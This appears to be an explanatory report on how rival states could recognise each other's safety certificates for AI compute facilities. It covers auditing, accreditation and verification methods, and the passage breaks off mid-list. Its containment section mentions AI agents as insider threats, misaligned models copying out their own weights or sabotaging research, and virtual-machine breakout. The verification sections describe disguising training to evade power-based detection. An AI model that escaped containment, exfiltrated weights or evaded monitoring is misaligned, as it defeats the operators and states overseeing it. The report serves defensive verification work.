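# Mutual recognition of AI compute facility safety certificates between rival states

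## What a facility certificate is and what mutual recognition means

A compute facility is a data centre, or a linked group of them, with enough AI chips to train or run advanced AI models. A safety certificate is a written statement that the facility met stated requirements, issued by an auditor independent of the company that runs it. Mutual recognition means that two states accept certificates from auditors in each other's territory, so neither has to repeat the audits. States already do this for ordinary goods. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) identifies more than 130 such agreements, most often for telecoms equipment, electronic goods and the manufacturing practices of medicine makers.

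No mutual recognition scheme for AI facility safety certificates appears to be in force as of December 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares how ready 24 countries were, at the end of August 2026, to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. This is a loose measure, because it combines all three abilities into one score and is not specific to facilities. Most of what is known about mutual recognition comes from other industries.

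### Why a state would care about a site it does not govern

A badly secured site in one country can hurt people in another. Thieves who copy a trained model can run it anywhere, and a model that slips out of its operators' control may move to other machines. The World Internet Conference says that AI risks spread across borders and that no single country can easily cover the whole chain from spotting a risk to responding to an incident.

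Governments also have a competitive motive. Safeguards take time and money, and a government that imposes them on its own companies does not want a rival's companies to skip them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because states would want assurance that others keep to the same standards and do not undercut them. Under the paper's scheme for domestic regulation, an independent assessor reviews any training run above a set amount of computing before it starts, and the run then takes place in a physically secure, cyber-secure and audited data centre.

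Rival states may be unable to get that assurance by sending inspectors, because the site is full of trade secrets and the host government may use it for work it would never show a foreign official. The alternative is to accept someone else's audit.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a large AI training site in State A and wants to sell its models in A's rival, State B. B allows the sale of a model only if the site where it was trained met B's security rules. One rule is that the operator must be able to halt a training run within ten minutes. Another is that only a named group of staff can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A certification body, which is an auditing firm in A, examines the site and issues a certificate. An accreditation body, also in A, has already vouched for that firm. A regulator in B must then decide whether to accept the certificate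 as proof that the site met B's rules.

B could also base other decisions on the certificate, such as whether its exporters may ship chips to the site. The comparison with ordinary goods is imperfect because the training site never enters B's territory. When a certified toaster arrives in B, officials there can test it themselves. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, expressly leaves governments free to run reasonable spot checks within their own territories.

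### From requirement to acceptance

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which two international standards organisations publish jointly, provides the standard vocabulary for this subject. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements, whether by testing, inspection, audit or certification. The term covers installations, so it can apply to a data centre.

A requirement is a stated need or expectation, and it can be detailed or general. An auditor can check a detailed one, such as "halt a run within ten minutes," with a stopwatch. ISO/IEC's definition of inspection also allows for general ones, such as "keep the weights secure," which inspectors apply by professional judgement. The vaguer B's rule is, the more of B's decision it leaves to an inspector in A.

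A certification scheme consists of the requirements, the kind of thing they apply to, and the method of checking that they are met. A government, a trade association, or even the certification body itself can own a scheme.

An audit means gathering information about the site and judging objectively how far it meets the requirements. An operator that checks its own site makes a first-party assessment and can issue at most a declaration. A customer's check is a second-party assessment. ISO/IEC group regulators with customers because regulators represent the people who rely on the site, so B's own inspectors, if A let them in, would also be making second-party assessments. Certification is a statement by a third party, which is independent of the operator and has no interest in the site as a user.

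This process ends with a certificate that covers only a stated scope, so a certificate for one hall of a data centre is not evidence about the hall next door. The certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own. The certification body repeats its checks from time to time, which is called surveillance, and can suspend the certificate temporarily or withdraw it permanently if the site stops meeting the requirements.

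A certificate is only as good as its requirements, and people often misunderstand this. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate under this standard attests that the organisation has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks. It does not attest that any particular system is safe. If the company in State A sent B's regulator this certificate, the regulator would learn that the company has a risk process, but would learn nothing about the ten minutes.

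An accreditation body assesses a certification body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. The accreditation body does not certify the site. Accreditation bodies also assess one another through worldwide associations. The current one is the Global Accreditation Cooperation, according to a notice on IAF's *What is certification?* (2021).

The last step is recognition by the regulator in B. The online technical dictionary Electropedia (*recognition*, 2013) defines recognition as acknowledging that someone else's assessment result is valid. That includes a finding that the site failed. Nothing earlier in the chain obliges B to take this step. Accreditation bodies can agree among themselves to treat each other's work as equal, but Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that such arrangements create no obligations for governments. The governments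 need their own agreement for that. Under it, each government designates (formally names) certification bodies on its territory, and the other accepts their findings, usually after satisfying itself that the bodies are competent.

### Same rules, equivalent rules, and a trusted finding

The regulator in B needs to know exactly what B would be agreeing to. Writers on AI governance sometimes obscure this by treating all cooperation of this sort as one thing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), for example, states that overlap, similarity, harmonisation and interoperability all get at the same concept, simplifying the governance landscape. Grouping them this way is reasonable for a company that has to follow many sets of rules, but it is too broad for the regulator.

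Harmonisation means that A and B write a single rule, for example that every training site must be able to halt a run within ten minutes. This is slow and costly, and legislatures may balk at what looks like a foreign requirement. Once the rule is in place, B's regulator still does not know whether a particular site in A meets it. The European Commission's *Implementing policy for external trade in the fields of standards* (2001) states that even where two countries have identical rules, one accepts the other's certificates only because it trusts the way the other checks.

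Suppose A has no ten-minute rule, and instead requires an automatic cut-off that trips when monitoring software detects trouble. Under equivalence, B could study A's rule, conclude that it protects people just as well, and treat any site that meets it as if the site had met B's own. B can grant equivalence unilaterally, and doing so does not oblige B to believe A's auditors. The European Commission describes equivalence as potentially powerful and little used. The two sides have to set out what their rules are for, agree that the aims match, and agree that each set of rules achieves them, one sector at a time. If either side substantially revises its rules, they will likely have to start again. This would probably happen often with AI rules, which have to keep up with changing technology.

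Mutual recognition can work without either state changing its rules. A's certification body tests the site against B's ten-minute rule and reports the result, which B accepts. This works even if A thinks B's rule is foolish or has no such rule itself. A government recognition agreement normally covers this kind of arrangement. Correia de Brito and colleagues stress that the importing state neither gives up nor adapts any of its safety objectives, and need not change its procedures for checking them. It recognises that certain named bodies abroad are competent to apply its rules.

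Britain offers a working example. It joined the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific-rim countries, in December 2024. According to the UK government's *National Treatment of Conformity Assessment Bodies*, a British testing body can now ask the approval body of another member, say Japan, for permission to test goods against Japanese rules. If Japan agrees, the testing happens in Britain and the goods need no second assessment in Japan. Britain has not adopted the Japanese rules or judged them equal to its own. Neither the British government nor the British accreditation body has a formal role in the approval. Between rivals, B's regulator could likewise vet a certification body in A without involving A's accreditation body. But CPTPP members are trading partners dealing in ordinary goods, and the British government can challenge a refusal that it thinks unfair.

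"Mutual recognition" also has a much more ambitious meaning. Inside the European Union, it is the principle that a good lawfully on sale in one member country can be sold in another, even if it does not fully meet the second country's technical rules. The European Commission warns readers not to confuse this principle with its recognition agreements with countries outside the Union. Recognizing another country's rules requires far more of the parties than those agreements do. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases of it, the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually deep economic integration and shared institutions, so it is unrealistic to expect the same of A and B.

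AI law already points towards the modest version. *Recital 127*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, encourages the European Commission to pursue recognition agreements with non-EU countries, so that results from assessment bodies there could count in the EU if those bodies met the Act's requirements. The recital concerns AI systems, though, not data centres.

Recognition of assessments requires no agreement on AI policy, so it is of interest to states that will never reach one. It does require trust in the assessor and some practical common ground. The assessor has to learn B's rules, which is unnecessary under equivalence. According to the European Commission, the two states also need broadly compatible ideas of what testing and approval involve, and certification systems that each finds acceptable. The Commission concedes that regulators are understandably reluctant to take part when a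 product may be hazardous, because they are handing part of their enforcement to bodies they do not control.

### Where State B's trust can fail

Everybody in the example might be honest and B could still end up with a worthless certificate. Somebody might also be lying. The regulator in B has at least these things to worry about:

- B's own rules may miss the danger, or the certificate's scope may leave out a linked building where the sensitive work happens. The site then passes fairly and is unsafe anyway.
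- The auditor may not see the real site. An operator can tidy up for a visit, and some faults are invisible even to a careful visitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers what it would take to build a data centre that rival states both trust, and concludes that much of the hardware is probably untrusted by default. Any of the many firms along the chip supply chain could have introduced a vulnerability, and it is unclear what would give both sides confidence that none had.
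- The certification body may be good at A's rules and bad at B's.
- The certification body may bend to State A. The ISO/IEC definition of a third party looks at independence from the operator and the users. A private audit firm that A's security services could quietly pressure would still look like a third party on paper.
- The accreditation body may bend in the same way, and its authority may come from A's government in the first place. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* treats accreditation as an indication of technical competence. B may have no doubts about competence and grave ones about loyalty.
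- The certificate may go stale. An operator can change its software or its staff the week after the audit. Suspension and withdrawal are, by definition, acts of the body that issued the certificate, so B's regulator cannot cancel it. The regulator can only stop accepting it, and has to find out first that something is wrong.
- A's authorities may do nothing about a bad auditor. Under a recognition agreement, the European Commission notes, a state has at most indirect control over the foreign bodies, through its relations with the other government. Between A and B, those relations are the problem.

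## What a compute facility certificate would have to prove

The regulator in State B has two rules so far: the operator must be able to halt a training run within ten minutes, and only a named group of staff can copy the weights. Suppose A's certification body sends over a certificate that simply calls the site safe. The regulator would not know what to do with it, because "safe" can mean at least four separate claims:

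- The building is reliable, so power, cooling and network links keep working when something breaks.
- The site protects its models and chips from theft.
- The operator contains the AI systems that run there, so they cannot get out or do things nobody authorised.
- The operator reports truthfully who uses how much computing.

The data centre certificates described below mostly concern the building, but B's regulator mostly cares about the other three claims. Between rivals, it also matters how much an auditor learns while gathering the evidence and how soon that evidence becomes outdated.

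### A reliable building

In December 2024 the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government agency, obtained a certificate for a data centre in the Riyadh area. EPI Certification, a Singapore company, issued it (*Certificate of Conformance*, 2024) against ANSI/TIA-942, an American standard that belongs to the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade body. A customer who trusts the engineers involved can rely on the certificate without any treaty.

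The site's design earned Rated-4, the highest of the standard's four ratings, which is for a data centre that can keep running after losing any one piece of equipment. The certificate covers architecture, telecoms, and electrical and mechanical engineering. EPI assessed only the design documents, so the certificate is no evidence that the builders followed them. It was valid for one year, until 19 December 2025.

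This page would not help B's regulator apply either of B's rules. It does not show whether the site contains any AI chips, how many there are or who rents them. It also does not show who can copy a model or whether anyone can stop a training run. "AI" appears only in the owner's name. These omissions are not EPI's fault, because it was applying TIA-942, a standard for data centre infrastructure. An engineer designing for Rated-4 tries to make sure that nothing can stop the machines, and can do that without considering how to stop them on purpose.

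To support the reliability claim in full, an auditor would compare the finished building with the drawings and watch what happens when someone cuts the power. The auditor would then know the floor plan, electrical layout and cooling capacity, which could help a saboteur and give a fair idea of how many chips the site could run. This evidence ages slowly because equipment such as transformers is seldom replaced. Evidence about the computing equipment ages faster. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, note that hardware in these centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A long training run therefore depends on software that works around the broken parts, and an operator can change that software at any time.

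The British standards company BSI launched a competing mark in January 2026, with separate modules for areas such as business continuity, carbon and water (*Mark of Trust launched to meet global surge for data centers*, 2026). One holder is BK Gulf, a building contractor in the United Arab Emirates, which met the availability and protection requirements of ISO/IEC 22237-1, part of an international series on data centre facilities. According to one of its managers, the certificate "is not a single-project accreditation". It covers a company that builds data centres, so a regulator would have to assess any particular hall separately. BSI also plans a version of the mark for facilities.

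*Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, from the standards body TIA, states that no single standard addresses every scenario and recommends combining several.

### Protection from theft

The usual scale for this claim comes from a 2024 report on securing model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by RAND, an American research institute. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by how strong an attacker the defences could hold off. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they also identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, SL1 defences can stop amateurs, SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a site that a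 state's hackers have made a priority target.

Before a level can be used for certification, somebody has to turn it into requirements and a method of checking them. The standards that companies already use do not do this for AI. The best known, ISO/IEC 27001, covers how an organisation manages information security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared ISO/IEC 27001 and several other standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It found that the most widely used standards work well in the settings they were written for, which do not include such sites.

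The gaps it lists include the monitoring of internal traffic, access to saved models and the security of remote server controls. Ordinary data centre security concentrates on traffic going in and out, but most of the traffic in a training site runs between the chips, in volumes too large for the usual inspection tools. Operators also save portable copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. Existing standards do not sufficiently cover who may access them. Staff restart and update servers remotely through small controllers, and an attacker who captures the network connecting these controllers could spread across the whole cluster.

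An operator could hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and still guard its model checkpoints poorly. B's regulator should therefore treat the certificate as a sign of good general security practice.

Standards written for AI data centres are only now appearing. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, found none at the time and recommended that governments develop one. Guo and Tomlinson still reported in July 2026 that established standards were lacking. Their draft threat analysis, which should lead to guidelines later, leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to a separate project. NIST held a workshop that month as part of an effort to write secure data centre standards. The agenda lists talks on a RAND SL3 standard and on a framework from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre (NIST, 2026).

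The most concrete text is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. The preliminary version 0.1, published in March, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls and so far covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead. Under the standard, the network has no connection to the outside world. Systems that handle model weights sit in an inner zone, which runs only software that the operator has tested and signed. People enter through double-door vestibules, and two authorised staff must be present at all times.

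One of the draft's measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the inner zone, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still cannot get the weights out. As IAPS points out, the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, too much for anyone to memorise. For illustration, sending a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) over a line limited to one megabit per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days of using the whole line. This measure would suit an auditor particularly well, because an auditor can check the limit with a simple measurement and without seeing any code. However, the draft warns that the limit may make training across several sites infeasible.

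The draft, though, gives the authority to approve the facility to the site's own chief security officer or site security manager, not to an independent auditor. In conformity assessment, this is called a first-party assessment, and B would be relying on the operator's own judgment.

SL5 would also be awkward to certify between rivals. It is meant to stop the most capable states in the world, and B may well be one of them, so A's auditors would in effect be assuring B that B's own spies cannot get in. B could check that only by seeing network diagrams, staff vetting files and the results of trial break-ins, which A's security services would guard above all from B. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that companies near the top of the scale will need help from their own state's intelligence agencies, so the auditor might have to examine those agencies too.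 SL3 looks like a more realistic level for a first certificate, because it concerns criminals and disloyal staff, whom neither state has much reason to help.

Auditors at any level learn a lot about how to break in, and they may also pick up secrets unrelated to the audit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Any scheme between rivals would therefore need rules to protect secrets during inspections.

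Evidence about staff and software, which change constantly, goes out of date sooner than evidence about walls and vestibules. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack has shrunk sharply since 2018. They add that traditional audits capture a single moment, and recommend building continuous monitoring into a site from the start. An annual certificate is therefore poorly suited to software that an operator must patch every week.

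### Containment of the AI systems

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may have passwords, network access and the ability to run code. Guo and Tomlinson therefore count agents among the "insiders" who could steal or sabotage. They also warn about breakout, in which an attacker escapes from a virtual machine, a sealed-off software environment, into the computer running it. Their recommendations include a mechanism that requires final human approval for critical actions.

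This claim has the least support. Thiergart and colleagues list misaligned AI models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, but their draft has no measures specific to that threat. They expect defences against states to overlap a good deal with defences against a model, and in places they are plainly right. The limit on outgoing data would slow a model that tried to send out its own weights just as it slows a human thief, but it would do nothing about a model that stayed inside and sabotaged the research.

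An operator would probably offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. That should make audits more consistent between auditors, but they would still assess a management process.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt a program that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an art installation, and assessed it against a German catalogue of criteria. Technical tests found inconsistent performance and gaps in the test procedures that paperwork alone could have missed. The system is tiny and the researchers assessed it themselves, but testing should matter even more for a training site, where much more can go wrong in putting written procedures into practice.

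An auditor would therefore want to run tests for containment. B's ten-minute rule is a good one to test. The auditor asks the operator, without warning, to halt a run, then times how long the halt takes. Other tests could check whether an agent can reach a network it should not, whether the monitoring software detects it, and whether a risky action is held until a human approves it. These tests reveal the weak points of the operator's monitoring, and some require access to the model itself, which may be the most valuable thing on the site.

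Test results may soon be out of date, because a sandbox that holds this month's model may not hold next month's more capable one. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a one-off evaluation is not enough for AI, but that constantly repeating the full evaluation can cost too much. They want standards to separate what an operator can monitor continuously, what needs a structured test at intervals, and which changes call for a formal reassessment. They write about AI products under EU law, but a facility scheme could use the same method. It could have software log every halt command, repeat the surprise drill each quarter, and, when the operator installs a much stronger model, suspend the certificate until someone has tested that model.

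### Truthful reports of computing use

A state may want to know that a site's operator is not secretly training a larger model than it admits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into checking that the declared uses are what the operator says they are, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A facility certificate can help with the first two checks but not the third, since nobody can certify a site they do not know about.

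The simplest evidence is a count of the chips. Inspectors count them and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. Without cameras or seals, the count is out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says states could start these inspections immediately, given access. An inventory would show the size of the site and whether chips had gone missing, which matters to any state that licenses chip exports, but it would reveal little about the work done there.

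Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips an operator declares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the consumption of one H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, at 700 watts. Ten thousand would draw 7 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. If an operator declares 10,000 chips and the site draws 70 megawatts, an inspector should ask why. According to the proposal, electricity data is also less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share. But total consumption does not show what the chips are doing.

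The pattern of a facility's power consumption might show whether it is training AI models. Training repeats a cycle about once a second, in which the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Inference, which is answering users' requests, has no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this cycle in the power drawn by a whole facility, even as the cycle speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. A fairly ordinary meter that takes two readings a second would be enough.

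They then tried eight ways of disguising training. Only one beat the method, hiding the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, that disguise also required roughly two to almost four times as much computing to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but a major limitation is that all the power data came from a simulation. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle triggers it.

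A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported measurements from real hardware. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained only on the declared work then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

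The method depends on the first recording being complete and free of tampering. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the alarm goes off almost constantly, so they at least know that something is wrong. If the operator tampers with the recording, hidden training may not set off the alarm. An operator who starts a new kind of work would presumably need a new recording. Kimpson tested one chip with a small model, while frontier sites have hundreds of thousands of chips.

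Power evidence may also conflict with protection from theft. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielding and dedicated power conditioning so that spies can't work out what a site is doing from its power lines. B would use its meter for much the same purpose, so the meter would probably have to go inside the protected area, where the draft requires a constant escort for any visitor without the highest clearance.

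Another approach, hardware attestation, lets a remote party check which software a machine is running before trusting it with any data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current chips. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The remote party then checks the signature. The memory stays encrypted throughout, so the check reveals very little. The check is easy to repeat, and it has to be repeated because the signed measurement covers only the software loaded at launch.

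Between rivals, a certificate is weakest where it depends on the chip manufacturer and on the physical security of the building. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's system requires trust in the vendor's keys and doesn't show where a machine is. Some proposals would establish location from how long a chip takes to answer servers around the world, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake the answer. Physical attack is a more basic problem. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to prove properties of large models, excludes attacks such as physically swapping the chips, and Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial chip-makers exclude physical attacks too. That may be reasonable for a bank renting cloud servers, but in State A the suspected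 cheat owns the building and can take as long as it likes to tamper with the hardware.

A verifier can compare a site's chip count with its activity records to find how much computing time is unexplained. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and the verifier confirms entries worth 7 million chip-hours, partly by re-running a sample of the work in a data centre that both states trust. That leaves 200,000 chip-hours unexplained. If a forbidden training run would need 5 million, the operator cannot have done it that month, but the same gap every month would add up to 5 million in 25 months. A certificate therefore has to cover a period, and somebody has to keep a running total of the unexplained hours. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that auditors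 of the largest data centres receive continuing, anonymised usage reports, which would suit this better than a yearly visit.

No data centre yet exists that both states trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that most technical verification methods still need years of research, and proposes relying on more physical access until they are ready. One of the simpler options it favours is a cap on the data passing between groups of chips, low enough to make joint training impractical but high enough to answer users. An auditor could check this cap without reading any code because, like the limit on outgoing data in the SL5 draft, it is a physical property of the site.

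Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of which methods are ready. They expect determined states to be able to get around chip features, network taps and power sensors until research makes substantial progress. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The two power studies, which appeared after both assessments, are progress, but both are still far from use at a working site. If A and B wanted a certificate for truthful reporting in 2027, it would have to rest mainly on counting chips, reading electricity meters and talking to people.

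### The audits that the law requires

Legislators have begun to require AI audits anyway. Illinois was the first of the American states with comprehensive frontier AI laws to require them. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that neither California's law nor New York's requires an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers every developer that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but requires audits only of those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls large frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each of these must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot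 depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, but can ban note-taking and insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The developer then publishes the report, which it may redact to protect trade secrets or US national security.

B's regulator would learn something useful about how a company behaves from an audit like this. The audit overlaps with two of the four claims, because the company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights and manages the risk of a model getting around oversight. But each company writes its own framework, so two developers could both pass while following quite different rules, and neither framework would have to include B's ten-minute rule.

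The Act also audits developers, not sites. A developer may train its models in several data centres, some of them rented. One data centre may serve many customers, and Guo and Tomlinson describe how this gives the users, the model owners and the building's operator reasons to distrust one another. A developer could be careful without its building being well guarded, or the reverse. A company that only rents out computing, and trains no frontier model itself, does not count as a developer under the Act. B's regulator would want both the developer's audit and the site's certificate, plus some proof that the audited company's model was trained at the certified site.

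Illinois has a small equivalence arrangement. The state can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of parts of its own Act if the federal rule requires audits at least as strict. This provision covers only US federal rules, so an audit under another country's law would not qualify through it. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in frontier model safety, but its audit provision does not require an accreditation body to check them first.

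## How accreditation makes one country's auditors credible in another

Illinois leaves each developer to find a competent auditor. B's regulator has a harder problem, because the certification body works in A and nobody in B has seen it do an audit. Accreditation deals with this by having A's accreditation body examine the certification body, and then having accreditation bodies from other countries examine A's.

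### How an accreditation body examines an auditor

Accreditation bodies work to a standard called ISO/IEC 17011. The bodies they examine work to other standards, depending on what they do. European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* lists eleven kinds of accredited work, and these could be useful at a compute facility:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What they could do at the site in State A |
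|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure how much power the site draws, or how fast data can leave it |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine the building and judge whether the weights are secure |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Audit how the operator manages security or AI risk |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Certify the site against set requirements, such as the ten-minute halt |

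A facility certificate would probably fit best under ISO/IEC 17065, because B wants it to cover the site more than the operator's management. The certification body could still use a laboratory's measurements and an inspector's findings as evidence.

When the certification body in A applies for accreditation, it has to name the standard and scheme it wants to work under, because a firm that is good at auditing food safety may not know how to audit the protection of model weights. The accreditation body then compares the firm's written procedures with the standard, clause by clause. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) for firms that certify AI management systems. One item, taken from ISO/IEC 42006, bars a firm from advising its certification clients on how to manage AI, information security, data protection or risk, so that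 it can't design an operator's security and then approve its own work.

A firm can have good procedures and ignore them, so the assessors also visit its offices, interview its auditors, read the files of past audits and watch an audit in progress. At a training site, watching an audit would put even more people inside a building where much is secret, and the operator would have to agree to it.

People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation, and for what scope. After that, the accreditation body makes surveillance visits, and it reassesses the firm at least every five years. If the quality of the firm's work declines, the accreditation body can suspend the accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it.

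### How accreditation bodies examine each other

B's regulator may reasonably question whether to trust A's accreditation body, which may owe its authority to A's government. Accreditation bodies usually address this concern through peer evaluation, in which bodies from other countries send a team to inspect the one in question. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), a regional association of accreditation bodies, publishes detailed rules for its peer evaluations. The description below uses the February edition (APAC, 2026), though APAC's *MRA series* lists a newer one from August.

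An accreditation body can apply once it has operated for three years and its own staff have taken applicants through a full cycle, from first application to re-accreditation. It must already have accredited at least two bodies in each scope it applies for. It sends its documents to the evaluation team three months before the visit. Where possible, each evaluator comes from a different economy. The body can object to the proposed team leader if it gives reasons. APAC also tries to prevent two bodies from leading evaluations of each other in quick succession, because each would be tempted to go easy on the other.

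The visit normally lasts a week. The evaluators read a sample of files to see whether the body chose assessors with the right expertise for each job. They also watch its assessors at work, at least once for each main standard, such as ISO/IEC 17065.

For certification, though, APAC tells its evaluators to watch only the assessment at the certification body's office. They would watch A's assessors review the certification body's files but would not go with them to the data centre. A would like this rule because it keeps foreign evaluators away from the chips, but B should like it less because B would be relying on an audit that nobody from outside A had watched.

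The accreditation body has to fix every failing before the other members vote on it. Under the voting rules in APAC (2025), three-quarters of the members must take part, and three-quarters of the yes and no votes must be in favour. If 40 members vote yes or no, 11 noes are enough to keep a body out. Each member has one vote, so B's accreditation body alone could not block or expel A's.

APAC repeats the evaluation at least every four years. Between evaluations, each body must report significant changes, including any change in its relationship with its government, and say how far they affect its impartiality. This rule directly addresses B's worry about loyalty, but it relies on each body to report on itself.

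If a body does not fix the problems the evaluators found, APAC can suspend its recognition, normally for up to six months, and then withdraw it. The body then also loses its membership and normally has to wait two years to reapply. B's regulator could not easily follow this process, because APAC keeps evaluation reports confidential, with limited exceptions for interested parties.

Peer evaluation is decent evidence of competence, which is what APAC designed it to establish. The evaluators also check for conflicts of interest, but a week of interviews and file reviews is unlikely to expose quiet pressure on an accreditation body from A's security services. The travel rules are another weak point between rivals, because APAC can run the evaluation remotely if a government keeps a travel warning in place for a long time.

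### The worldwide arrangement

The Global Accreditation Cooperation, a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, replaced two older associations on 1 January 2026. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) had covered mainly laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) had covered certification. The two had agreed in 2019 to merge. Members of the new association agree to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable, under a single arrangement for everything the two older associations covered.

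Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), the worldwide body, had 126 full members and six regional groups in January 2026, according to European Accreditation. The regional groups do much of the inspecting, and Global ACI evaluates the groups. It evaluates European Accreditation, the group for Europe, every four years. According to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), the regional groups keep this role after the merger that created Global ACI, and existing accreditations remain valid.

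B therefore has to rely on a chain of organisations. The certification body vouches for the data centre, A's accreditation body vouches for the certification body, a regional group vouches for the accreditation body, and the worldwide association vouches for the group. Only the certification body, and perhaps an assessor from A who came to watch, has been inside the data centre.

The United States and China have both taken part in this system for years. According to ANAB's *International Recognition*, ANAB, a private American accreditation body, has signed the new worldwide arrangement and those of APAC and the group for the Americas. China's national accreditation body, CNAS, which works under government authority, signed both older worldwide arrangements and APAC's.

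CNAS's position in the new arrangement is less certain. IAF (2025) said before the merger that existing signatories could be accepted into it with the same scopes. *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter from the new association to regulators, published by Australia's accreditation body, NATA, reports that most but not all former members had transferred by mid-April 2026. CNAS can therefore join easily, but it may not have done so yet.

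The older arrangements still show that American and Chinese accreditation bodies can work under common rules while their governments are rivals. But those bodies did so mostly for ordinary commercial work, where a wrong certificate would seldom have threatened either country's security.

### What it would take to add compute facilities

Accreditation bodies cannot accredit auditors for a compute facility scheme until someone has written the scheme. The scheme needs an owner to publish its criteria and keep them up to date. Accreditation bodies then need assessors who understand the work, and the international arrangement has to cover the scheme.

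The food industry offers a precedent for the last part. Accreditation arrangements sort their documents into levels:

- Level 1 is ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies.
- Level 2 is the kind of work, such as inspection or certification.
- Level 3 is the general standard for the bodies that do it, such as ISO/IEC 17065.
- Level 4 adds rules for auditors in one sector.
- Level 5 is what the audited company itself must meet.

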